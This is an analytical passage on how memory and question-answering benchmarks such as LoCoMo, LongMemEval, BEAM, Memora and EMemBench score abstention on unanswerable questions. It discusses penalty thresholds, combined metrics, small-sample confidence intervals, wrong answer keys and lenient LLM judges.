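In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions with a stated penalty $\lambda$ for each error, ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. Answering gives a better expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At 100 points this threshold is about 99%, but the models still answered almost every question. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also used a 100-point penalty in prompts for 11 leading models.

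The loss in score was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. For penalties of 10 or more, and on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash scored −0.517 and GPT-5-nano −0.688. Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether it answered or abstained. The scores rose to −0.169 and −0.004, still below the 0 that abstaining on every question would have earned. The stated confidence wasn't accurate enough to do better. For every model they list, its average gap from actual accuracy on these questions was at least 0.47.

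Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Under Kalai and colleagues' 2026 wording with $t=0.75$, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average, and all 12 scored below a system that always abstains. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate rose to 91%. However, raising the threshold $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 did not increase abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

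The models may have estimated their own accuracy poorly, so Moon also gave them a prompt with a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. One larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46 on a smaller set of questions. But when it had to decide whether to give its own answers, with the extra line in the prompt, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

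Applying a threshold outside the model at least makes the share of questions answered depend on $t$. Moon estimated each answer's chance of being right from the model's own judgement of it, corrected with labelled examples, and released only answers whose estimates were above the threshold. This system answered 46% of questions at $t=0.5$, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Its score depended on having suitable examples, though. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure facts, the system's score at $t=0.75$ was worse than it would have been if it had always abstained.

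However, Moon reports that in the case study from Kalai and colleagues' 2026 version, four leading models abstained more as $t$ rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. These studies used different models, questions and wording, and wording alone can matter a lot. In Moon's tests, two paraphrases of the same rule at the same threshold led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

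These experiments don't refute Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, because that argument concerns the grading that shapes a model during its development, while the experiments state a new rule to a finished model. They do show that adding a sentence to the prompt is a weak fix. Training with penalties for errors tests the argument more directly.

Mohsin and colleagues make a different objection, that hallucination is inevitable. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's reply on the first question, the second model's reply on the second, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Kalai and colleagues reply to earlier claims of this kind by describing a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states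 a falsehood. I find no conflict between the two results, because no model can answer every question correctly, but a model that may abstain doesn't have to answer every question.

 Abstaining on some of them is enough.

Some replies also don't fit neatly into the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. For example, when asked who moved the mug, the robot gave a time window but no name, and a grader has to assign that reply to one of the three.

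### When some questions have no answer

So far we have assumed that every question has a right answer. But tests of agents' memory often include unanswerable questions and give a point for abstaining on them, so guessing on one forfeits that point even if errors aren't penalized.

The size of that cost depends on how many questions are unanswerable. The following condition is a derivation made here, not a published result. Suppose a question is unanswerable with probability $q$, and the system's best guess is right with probability $p$ if the question is answerable. A right answer earns 1 point, a correct abstention earns 1 point, and everything else earns 0. Answering then earns $(1-q)p$ on average and abstaining earns $q$, so answering pays when

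$$(1-q)\,p>q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If 6% of the questions are unanswerable, as in one test on long conversations, guessing raises the expected score when $p$ is above 0.06. At 22.4%, as in another such test, $p$ has to be above 0.29. At 50%, as in some tests on robots and video, guessing never raises the expected score, because $p$ would have to be above 1.

The format of the question sets a minimum for $p$. A blind guess at a yes/no question is right half the time, and a blind guess among four directions is right a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues stop their games after 200 steps, so a blind guess at the step when something happened is right about once in 200.

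| Format | Chance of a blind guess | Pays at 6% unanswerable? | Pays at 22.4%? | Pays at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four directions | 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| One step in 200 | 0.005 | No | No | No |

Informed guesses are usually better than blind ones. In a survival game, for example, players tend to collect wood early, so if the question is when a player collected wood, "step 5" is a better guess than a random number.

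The table also holds only if nothing hints at which questions are unanswerable, and a search of the log can provide such a hint. Suppose, as an invented example, that the search comes back empty for 90% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. On the test with 22.4% unanswerable questions, an empty search raises $q$ to 72%, and the system should abstain however good its guess is. On the test with 6%, an empty search raises $q$ only to 36%, and guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining if $p$ is above 0.57.

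Also deducting a point for each error makes guessing less attractive. Answering now scores $2(1-q)p-1$ on average, which is higher than the average score for abstaining when $p>(1+q)/(2(1-q))$. This threshold is 0.56 when 6% of questions are unanswerable and 0.79 when 22.4% are. When a third or more are unanswerable, guessing never scores higher than abstaining. A blind guess at a yes/no question no longer helps in any of the three cases.

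A question counts as "answerable" here if the full record contains the answer, even if the model doesn't have that record. If a summary left out the mug, the test therefore counts an honest "I no longer have the details" as a needless abstention. Without a penalty for errors, that reply scores zero, the same as a made-up location.

### What the measures count

Every reply to a mixed test falls into one of five groups. Write $R$ for right answers, $W$ for wrong answers to answerable questions, $N$ for needless abstentions, $C$ for correct abstentions, and $G$ for guesses on unanswerable questions. The usual measures are then:

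- **Coverage**, the share of all questions that the system answers: $(R+W+G)/(R+W+N+C+G)$.
- **Selective accuracy**, the share of those answers that are right: $R/(R+W+G)$.
- **Abstention recall**, the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains: $C/(C+G)$.
- **Abstention precision**, the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions: $C/(C+N)$.

Coverage and selective accuracy should be reported together, because a system can reach high selective accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. If the system gives a confidence score with each answer, evaluators can rank the answers by confidence and compute the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) calls this error rate the risk at a given coverage.

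Abstention recall and precision should be reported together for a similar reason. A system that always abstains has perfect recall, and only its precision shows that it also abstains on answerable questions.

*EMemBench* combines answering and abstaining in a measure it calls F1. Its precision is the selective accuracy above, and its recall is the share of answerable questions that the system gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

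$$F_1=\frac{2R}{(R+W+G)+(R+W+N)} .$$

(This formula leaves out the partial credit that Li and colleagues give for near matches in text answers.) A correct abstention adds nothing to the numerator and helps only by keeping a wrong answer out of the denominator. One more answer therefore raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so F1 still encourages a lot of guessing. For example, a system with an F1 of 0.5 gains from any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right.

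One can also choose the balance directly with a weighted joint score,

$$J_w=w\,\frac{R}{R+W+N}+(1-w)\,\frac{C}{C+G},$$

where $w$ is the weight on answerable questions. If $w$ equals their share of the test, $J_w$ is the ordinary score with correct abstentions credited. Setting $w=0.5$ gives both kinds of question equal weight, however few of them are unanswerable.

All of these measures need a grader that recognises an abstention. Some tests require an exact phrase, while others use an LLM judge, a language model that sorts free-text replies into right, wrong and abstaining. The choice can change the result considerably. Under the original wording in Moon's tests, the judge counted 12.7% of replies as abstaining explicitly in the first sentence, and another 7.7% as abstaining without saying so there. A simple program that searched the first sentence for abstention phrases missed the second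 group, which contained nearly every abstention from three of the four model families.

### Two systems and a hundred questions

A hypothetical test has 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. System A always answers, and gets 56 right and 44 wrong, including all 20 unanswerable questions. System B gets 50 right and 12 wrong, with 10 of its errors on answerable questions and 2 on unanswerable ones. It abstains on the other 38, correctly on 18 unanswerable questions and needlessly on 20 answerable ones. A third system replies "I don't know" to everything.

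| Measure | System A | System B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Selective accuracy | 56% | 81% | Undefined |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Abstention precision | Undefined | 47% | 20% |
| *EMemBench*'s F1 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Joint score, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Points, abstentions worth nothing | 56 | 50 | 0 |
| Points, correct abstentions credited | 56 | 68 | 20 |
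| Points, one off per error, abstentions worth nothing | 12 | 38 | 0 |
| Points, one off per error, correct abstentions credited | 12 | 56 | 20 |

System A scores higher only when abstentions earn no points, as in nine of Kalai and colleagues' ten benchmarks. Suppose B is the same model as A with a filter that withholds doubtful answers. The filter has withheld 38 answers, of which 6 were right and 32 were wrong. Ordinary grading lowers B's score for the 6 right answers it lost but gives it no credit for the 32 errors it avoided.

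B overtakes A once the penalty per error exceeds about 0.19 points. As the penalty grows, both systems eventually score below the zero they would get by abstaining on every question. At 3 points per error, the penalty for $t=0.75$, A scores −76 and B scores 14. At 9 points, A scores −340 and B scores −58, so B would have to abstain more often to score above zero.

Crediting correct abstentions doesn't always favour B either, because the result depends on the share of unanswerable questions. Suppose both systems keep the same success rates on each kind of question, but only 6% of the questions are unanswerable. A, which never abstains, then gets about 66 points out of 100, and B gets about 64. B scores higher once the unanswerable share passes about 8%. At 50%, A gets 35 points, B gets 76, and the system that says "I don't know" to everything gets 50, which is also more than A.

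## Tests on long conversation histories

Developers of memory systems such as Mem0 and A-MEM usually test them on long conversations rather than on logs of actions. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents another such system, describes LoCoMo and LongMemEval as the two most widely used public tests. Each consists of dozens of chat sessions and questions about them, with messages in place of observations. People choose what to mention in a conversation, so, as with the robot and the cat, the absence of a fact is only weak evidence that it is false. For example, Anna may own a car that she never mentions.

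### LoCoMo's adversarial questions

LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) is a collection of conversations, each a series of chats between two invented people. Language models wrote the messages from a persona and a timeline of life events for each speaker, and human annotators checked the conversations for consistency. The original collection had 50 conversations, but later work mostly uses a set of ten, with about 600 messages and 16,000 tokens each. A current model can read one of these in a single prompt.

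*LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports 1,986 questions for the ten conversations. Subtracting the counts that *AMA* (2026) gives for the four answerable types leaves 446 questions of the fifth type.

| Type | Questions | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | One fact from one session |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Facts from several sessions |
| Temporal | 321 | Dates or the order of events |
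| Open-domain | 96 | The conversation plus general knowledge |
| Adversarial | 446 | An abstention |

The adversarial questions have false premises and often closely resemble something in the conversation. Suppose Anna talks about the bowl she made in her pottery class, and the question is what Ben made in his. A similarity search will return Anna's bowl, for the same reason that a search for the vase returned the red mug.

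LoCoMo's original scoring uses word overlap with the reference answer for the first four question types and checks for a refusal in the fifth. Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, followed this scheme and gave a point on the fifth type only if the reply contained the phrase "no information available". A reply such as "Ben never mentions a pottery class" would score zero, although it is a better answer than the required phrase.

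They did change the prompts. Earlier studies had used different prompts for different types of question and had turned the adversarial ones into multiple choice. A system could then tell from the format that a question might be unanswerable, which it can't do when a user simply asks something. Terranova and colleagues used one prompt for every type. These are some of their results for GPT-4o mini, out of 100:

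| What the model received | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Temporal | Open-domain | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 31.8 | 19.9 | 12.2 | 55.9 | 52.9 |
| The ten most similar messages | 30.0 | 31.8 | 11.6 | 49.4 | 84.3 |
| The same, with instructions rewritten after errors | 15.6 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 22.8 | 93.1 |

The rewritten instructions raised the adversarial score by 9 points and roughly halved most of the others, so the model was probably abstaining more on all types of question. Smaller models show a more extreme version of this pattern. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model using A-MEM scored 65 on the adversarial questions and less than 4 on each of the other types. Its overall score would be around 17, while a program that always replied "no information available" would get about 22.

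The Llama model did better when shown three similar questions from another conversation, along with its earlier answers, the correct answers and its own comments on them. Compared with plain search, this raised its adversarial score from 14 to 72 and its single-hop score from 6 to 19. But the same method lowered GPT-4o mini's adversarial score from 84 to 78.

### Why so many papers leave them out

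Many papers on memory systems drop the 446 adversarial questions and report results on the other 1,540. *Agent Zero Memory* even describes LoCoMo as a test of 1,540 questions in four categories, without mentioning a fifth. Others give reasons:

- **There are no reference answers.** Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *SAGE*, give this reason and cite the papers on Mem0 and A-MEM for it.
- **The questions test a different ability.** Wang and colleagues add that the questions test abstention and not how well a system writes memories. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) has a similar argument, and adds that most of the systems it uses for comparison don't support such questions.
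- **Other papers leave them out.** *RecMem* (2026) refers to "standard protocols" and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) to prior work. The company Memori Labs, in Memori Labs' *LoCoMo Benchmark Experiments*, wants a fair comparison with published results.

The first reason is weak. The correct response to every adversarial question is to abstain, so a grader doesn't need a separate reference answer for each. Terranova and colleagues scored these questions, as does *LoCoMo* in EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks. Lack of support in older systems isn't much of an obstacle either, since Terranova and colleagues got scores for A-MEM using the same prompt for every question.

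The argument that adversarial questions test a different ability is stronger. A memory system that stores nothing could score perfectly on them, so a single average over all five question types can be misleading. But this is a reason to report the adversarial score separately rather than leave it out. The memory system also affects that score. GPT-4o mini scored 53 when it received the whole conversation and 84 when it received only ten messages. A developer choosing between those two setups would want to know about the 31-point difference.

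Researchers reasonably want their scores to be comparable with earlier ones, but each paper that follows the custom makes it harder for the next to depart from it. Reporting both the 1,540-question score and the adversarial score would solve this.

A leaderboard based on the 1,540 questions can measure how often a system finds and uses a fact that is in the conversation, provided the systems use the same answering model and grader. Because it leaves out the unanswerable questions, it can't measure what a system does when the fact is missing, and it gives no reward for abstaining. GPT-4o mini with the whole conversation was misled by almost half of the false premises, but it beats plain search on three of the four remaining question types, so it could still rank higher.

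Some scores for the adversarial class do exist from 2026. Wizwand's *Long-context Conversational Question Answering on LoCoMo Adversarial*, a page that collects results from papers, lists 57.9% for a system called MIRIX, 55.1% for EviMem and 43.4% for a method that searches once. Wizwand's *Long-context Conversational Question Answering on LoCoMo Overall* lists 75.9%, 76.5% and 66.4% for the same three, so they scored 18 to 23 points lower on the adversarial questions than overall. MIRIX is ahead of EviMem on the adversarial questions and behind it overall, but the adversarial gap of under 3 points on 446 questions is too small to rank them.

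### LongMemEval's thirty false premises

LoCoMo's speakers are two friends chatting, while LongMemEval consists of conversations between a user and an AI assistant. (Its 2026 successor, LongMemEval-V2, covers web agents.) Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, started from a list of 164 user attributes, such as pets, commuting and job promotions. They then

1. had a language model write a background story for an attribute and propose questions about it;
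2. filtered and rewrote the questions by hand, keeping about 5% of them;
3. split each answer into the separate facts it depends on;
4. had two models act out a chat for each fact, in which the user mentions it in passing;
5. hid these chats among unrelated ones.

For example, a user asks for help insuring a car they have bought but never directly announces the purchase. Experts edited about 70% of the chats. The standard version has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and a longer one has about 1.5 million.

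Wu and colleagues made 30 of the test's 500 questions unanswerable by changing a detail in ordinary questions so that the premise was false. Vectorize, a company that publishes item-by-item results, gives the example "What did I bake for my uncle's birthday party?" The user had baked for a niece's party and never mentioned an uncle's. The system replied that it had no record of the user baking for an uncle, but that the user had made a lemon blueberry cake for the niece. This is a good abstention because a user who had mixed up the two relatives now has the answer.

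Another question was how many engineers the user led after starting as "Software Engineer Manager". The user had actually started as Senior Software Engineer. A system replied that the user led five engineers "in your new role as Senior Software Engineer", and Vectorize lists the reply as wrong. The system used the right job title but didn't say that the question had the wrong one, so a reader who only wanted the number could miss the difference. The reply could be classed as a guess or as a clumsy correction, and with only 30 questions, each such decision moves the score by 3.3 points.

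An LLM judge, GPT-4o, makes these decisions. Wu and colleagues compared them with human experts' decisions. On the unanswerable questions, the judge and the experts agreed on 29 of 30 replies by GPT-4o and 27 of 30 replies by a small Llama model. Agreement across all question types was 97% to 98%, so the judge was slightly less reliable on unanswerable questions than on most other types.

### What the first models scored

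The original results, from 2024, are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o got 87.0% of the questions right when it received only the sessions with the evidence, and 60.6% when it received the full 115,000-token history. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Prompting GPT-4o to take notes before answering raised its scores to 92.4% and 64.0%, but the gap stayed about the same. So most of the errors on the full history came from having to find the evidence among so much other text.

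Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, in August 2024. The assistants' memory worked only through their websites, so five annotators typed in the conversations, three to six sessions for each of 97 questions. They asked each question in a new session and then cleared the memory. ChatGPT answered 58% of the questions correctly with GPT-4o and 71% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Coze answered 33% correctly with GPT-4o and 25% with GPT-3.5. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole history directly.

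Most of Coze's errors came from failing to record a fact. ChatGPT usually recorded the fact but often altered it later while compressing its notes, so the original was gone by the time someone asked. Wu and colleagues ran the trial with an early version of the dataset that had no unanswerable questions, so the trial did not test whether the two assistants could recognise a false premise.

### How precise is a score on thirty questions?

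By 2026, overall scores were much higher. The company Mem0 lists 94.4% for its memory system, also called Mem0, 92.8% for ByteRover and 71.2% for Zep. It warns that the three results come from different models, judges and search settings.

These figures give very little information about abstention. A system that answered all 470 ordinary questions correctly and guessed on all 30 unanswerable ones would score 94.0%. ByteRover could therefore have scored its 92.8% without ever abstaining, and Mem0 could have scored its 94.4%, or 472 right answers, with only two correct abstentions. Breaking the score down by question type doesn't necessarily separate out the unanswerable questions. Vectorize's pages list the engineer question under "knowledge-update" and the birthday question under "single-session-user", the types from which they were made.

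Even a separate score on the 30 questions would be imprecise. Suppose a system gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions right. One standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For $n=30$ this gives:

| Correct abstentions | Score | 95% interval |
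|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 89% to 100% |

A system with a perfect score might still guess on one false premise in ten. On LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 83%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the questions come from only ten conversations, and a system that misreads one conversation may miss several questions about it.

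Comparing two systems on the same 30 questions is a little easier, because only the questions on which they differ matter. If one system wins all five questions on which they differ, the chance of a result this lopsided between equally good systems is about 6%. With six out of six, it is about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, one system therefore needs a lead of at least six questions, or 20 percentage points, to count as better at abstaining. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes by the judge, which could move the score by several more points.

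Newer tests have a larger share of such questions. *EngramaBench* (2026) has 40 adversarial queries out of 150, eight for each of five invented people. But 40 questions are still few, so a score of 80% on them has a confidence interval of roughly 65% to 90%.

### Up to ten million tokens

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark of 100 conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens. Language models wrote the conversations from detailed plans of an invented user's life. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. One of these abilities is abstention, so the benchmark has 200 unanswerable questions. Annotators broke the ideal answer to each question into separate points, and an LLM judge scores a response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each point.

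A model wrote the abstention questions from the plan of a conversation, and a human reviewer selected the valid ones. But the finished conversation contains details that are not in the plan, and nobody can easily confirm that something is absent from 10 million tokens. Some of these questions may therefore have an answer in the conversation.

Tavakoli and colleagues compared three setups. The first puts as much of the conversation in the prompt as fits. The second searches for the five most similar exchanges. The third, their own system LIGHT, combines a search with the latest messages and a set of running notes. At 1 million tokens, the abstention scores were:

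| Model | Conversation in prompt | Search | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

For all four models, LIGHT had the highest average over the ten abilities, but plain search had the highest abstention score. LIGHT never beat plain search on abstention at the other lengths either. A likely reason is that LIGHT gives the model more text, including more that looks like an answer. This fits Terranova and colleagues' result for GPT-4o mini, which resisted false premises much better with ten messages than with the whole conversation.

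Most setups scored higher on abstention than on any of the other nine abilities, and Tavakoli and colleagues call it the strongest ability. The score may overstate that ability, because a system that often fails to find anything will also abstain on many unanswerable questions. With plain search at 1 million tokens, the four models scored only about 0.4 on recalling simple facts. The abstention score is reported without a count of needless abstentions, which would show whether failed searches raised it.

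### Facts that used to be true

The false premises in these tests concern things nobody said, but an assistant used for months also has to handle statements that people later take back. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Recall to Forgetting* that earlier tests barely cover such retractions. By their count, 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two sessions.

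Their benchmark, Memora, simulates ten users for a week, a month or a quarter. A quarter has nearly 2,000 sessions per user, and a typical question about it draws on 28 of them, with about 15 updates or deletions along the way. One user, for instance, grows bored of Christopher Nolan's films and later asks for a recommendation. Each question has a list of facts that the reply should contain and a list of outdated facts that it shouldn't. The score is

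$$\text{FAMA}=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA}-\lambda(1-\text{FAA})\bigr),\qquad \lambda=\frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}}+N_{\text{forget}}}.$$

MPA is the share of required facts that the reply includes, FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and the two $N$s are the numbers of required and outdated facts. If a question has three required facts and one outdated fact, a reply that includes all four gets a score of $1-0.25=0.75$.

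This penalises a kind of error that ordinary accuracy can miss, but it doesn't reward abstaining. MPA can't go below zero, so a system that has lost all the required facts scores 0 whether it answers "I no longer know" or confidently lists outdated facts.

Scores on Memora are still low. *When Memory Spans Months*, a post from Genies, where several of the Memora researchers work, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 22 out of 100 on recalling facts over three months, or 25 with extra reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 22, or 23 with extra reasoning. These are spot checks on one simulated user, so they give only a rough idea of how newer models do.

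In the main study, the penalty for outdated facts was larger over a quarter than over a week for most of the dedicated memory systems. A-MEM's penalty rose from 9 to 38 points on a scale that adds up three tasks worth 100 points each. The penalty shrank for models that read the conversation directly. Genies attributes this to old facts dropping out of the context window, which left the models with fewer outdated facts to repeat.

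### Wrong answer keys and lenient judges

All of these scores depend on the reference answers being right. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) checked the 1,540 answerable questions and found 99 wrong reference answers, or 6.4%. A perfect system would therefore score only about 93.6%. Of the wrong answers, 24 attributed a statement to the wrong speaker, and another gave the wrong date for "last Saturday".

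In one of the errors, the reference answer to a question about a car is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only the words "this beauty" and a picture captioned "a red sports car". The car's model comes from a search term that an annotator used to find the picture, and no memory system receives that term. The question is therefore labeled answerable even though the text doesn't contain the answer, and a system that correctly says nobody named the car's model loses the point. The audit didn't cover the 446 adversarial questions, which could include answerable questions labeled unanswerable.

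Many later papers, such as *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025), have replaced LoCoMo's word-overlap score with an LLM judge, often GPT-4o mini. The same audit by penfieldlabs tested the judge by generating a wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions that stayed on topic but left out every specific detail. The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers, but it caught about 89% of those with concrete errors, such as a wrong name or date.

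Results in *SAGE* also suggest that the judge was lenient. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters got 91 out of 100, although its word-overlap score was 9. The much stronger GPT-4o mini got 52 from the judge and 37 for word overlap. The small model is unlikely to have remembered the conversations so much better than GPT-4o mini. Its low word-overlap score doesn't mean that nearly all of its answers were wrong, though, because word overlap is a crude measure and long replies score lower on it.

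A lenient judge increases the incentive to guess. On the 1,540 questions, answering "I can't find that" scores zero, while a vague reply on the right topic passes almost two-thirds of the time. A system can produce such a reply whenever its search finds the right conversation but misses the detail.

penfieldlabs criticizes LongMemEval for a different reason. Its standard version fits into the context window of most current models, so a system can do well without any memory. The audit cites a test by the company Mastra in which GPT-4o scored 60.2% with the full history in the prompt, close to Wu and colleagues' 60.6%, and 84.2% with a compressed version. Compression can therefore help even when the whole history fits in the context window. But a high score doesn't show that a system could find the same fact, or detect that it is missing, in a history too long to read at once.

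## Tests on agents' own action records

A claim that never comes up in a conversation may be false, or it may be true but unsaid. This is less of a problem for agents that act inside a computer program, because the program tracks everything that happens, including things the agent never saw. A benchmark can then compute the right answer without relying on a person or a model to supply it.

### Questions computed from a game's true state

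Li and colleagues built EMemBench in this way. Its agents play 15 text adventures, such as *Zork*, in which the player types commands and reads descriptions. They also play Crafter, a survival game that the agent sees as small overhead pictures. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps. In the background, the benchmark logs the agent's location, inventory and score. For Crafter, it also logs the map and the agent's coordinates and health.

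Short programs called templates then turn the log into questions. Take the template "At which step did you first gain [item]?" The program

1. finds the items that the agent gained during the episode;
2. picks one, for example a lamp, and puts it into the question;
3. reads the correct step number off the log.

The template's precondition is that the agent gained the item at some point. To make an unanswerable question, the benchmark deliberately breaks this precondition by inserting an item that exists in the game but that the agent never picked up, such as a sword. This avoids the need for someone to read through 200 steps to confirm that the sword is missing.

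The benchmark has 39 templates for the text games and 37 for Crafter. It uses each at most twice per episode and adds the unanswerable questions, which gives about 80 questions. A model then rewords them, and an automatic check rejects any rewording that changes a number or a game term.

Some of the resulting labels are still open to dispute. The published rule lets any template serve for unanswerable questions, including some that have a correct answer. For a question about whether the agent had a sword at a certain step, the correct answer is "no" if it never had one, but the benchmark's label is "not answerable". For a question about how often a word appears in the observations, the correct answer is 0 if it never appears. If the benchmark applies its rule literally, a model that reads the whole log carefully can score lower on such questions than one that found nothing.

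An "answerable" label can be debatable too. One Crafter question asks how many different trees the player came across. A model replied "not answerable" because trees leave the picture and come back, and without map coordinates it couldn't tell an old tree from a new one. The benchmark's answer is 18, counted from all the parts of the true map that were ever in view. An observer that tracked its own movements perfectly could also reach 18, so the label is defensible. But the model had a sensible reason to abstain, and its reply counts as an error.

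### Scores by type of question

In EMemBench's main setting, each agent plays its own games and then answers questions about them. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. Each model either read the log in its prompt or used one of three memory systems: Mem0, A-MEM, or LangMem, a toolkit from LangChain. The table gives GPT-5.1's percentage scores on the text games, with an example of each question type.

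| Type | Example | In-context | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | What did you do at step 40? | 76.7 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 51.4 |
| Multi-hop | Where were you three steps after first getting the lamp? | 35.7 | 8.7 | 33.0 | 34.6 |
| Induction | How many different places did you visit? | 30.7 | 23.0 | 34.2 | 21.0 |
| Spatial | How far apart are the places you were in at steps 20 and 90? | 34.5 | 13.5 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
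| Temporal | Did you have the key before you first got the lamp? | 54.1 | 53.5 | 70.1 | 62.7 |
| Logical | Where did you gain the most items? | 57.6 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 63.2 |
| Adversarial | When did you first gain the sword? (never) | 46.9 | 92.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 |
| Overall | | 49.7 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 49.9 |

In-context reading, LangMem and A-MEM score about the same overall. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the text games had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across random seeds, so gaps of a point or less are not meaningful. A-MEM did help the two Qwen models, raising the overall score from 40.8 to 51.4 for one and from 44.9 to 51.9 for the other.

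In Crafter, GPT-5.1 reading in context had the best overall score, 43.8. A-MEM was the only memory system tested there, since Mem0 and LangMem can't process images. All of these models now have successors, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. They are more useful for comparing ways of storing the same kind of record.

Results from conversation tests don't carry over well to these games. The three memory systems raised scores on temporal questions by 17 to 35 points over in-context reading on LoCoMo, but lowered them by 7 to 14 points on the text games with Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues suggest that conversations often state dates outright, so a search can find them, while compressing an agent's log blurs the order of its steps. That fits the Qwen3-32B results, but with GPT-5.1, both LangMem and A-MEM scored higher than in-context reading on temporal questions,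 so the answering model also matters.

### The agent's own games or one shared log

If each agent plays its own games, each also gets different questions, and some logs may be easier to answer questions about than others. Li and colleagues therefore added a second setting, in which another model, GPT-4.1, played each text game once and every system answered the same questions about those logs.

With GPT-5.1 as the answering model, in-context reading did better on the shared logs than on its own games. The memory systems, especially LangMem and A-MEM, did better on their own games. Li and colleagues think this is because memory systems are designed to store and organise information while acting. I'm not sure this explains the result for in-context reading, since it has a log to read in both settings. GPT-4.1's games may have produced logs that suit in-context reading better.

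Differences in episode length don't account for the ranking, although the memory systems did score lower on longer episodes. Mem0 averaged 44% on episodes that ended early and 29% on those that reached the 200-step limit, and the other memory systems showed smaller drops. An agent that gets its character killed early might therefore face easier questions. To control for this, Li and colleagues ran a version in which every question concerns only the first 50 steps. GPT-5.1's overall scores on the text games were 49.3 in context, 37.7 with Mem0, 48.6 with LangMem and 49.6 with A-MEM, all within 1.5 points of the originals.

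### Why the weakest memory caught the most false premises

With GPT-5.1, Mem0 had the lowest overall score but the highest score on unanswerable questions. It got 92.1% of the unanswerable questions right and only 43.4% of the single-hop ones. In-context reading got 76.7% of the single-hop questions right but failed to abstain on more than half of the unanswerable ones, even though it had the log.

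An obvious explanation, as with plain search on BEAM, is that a memory system abstains often when it finds little. If so, Mem0 should also have abstained on many questions that could be answered from the log.

Li and colleagues counted these needless abstentions for people but published no such count for the models. Their other scores allow a rough estimate, though. Let $u$ be the share of unanswerable questions, $a$ the score on them, $A$ the overall accuracy, and $F_1$ the benchmark's combined measure. Correct abstentions then make up a share $au$ of all questions and right answers a share $A-au$. Putting these into the formula for $F_1$ and solving for the share of needless abstentions, $N$, gives

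$$N = 2-u-au-\frac{2(A-au)}{F_1}.$$

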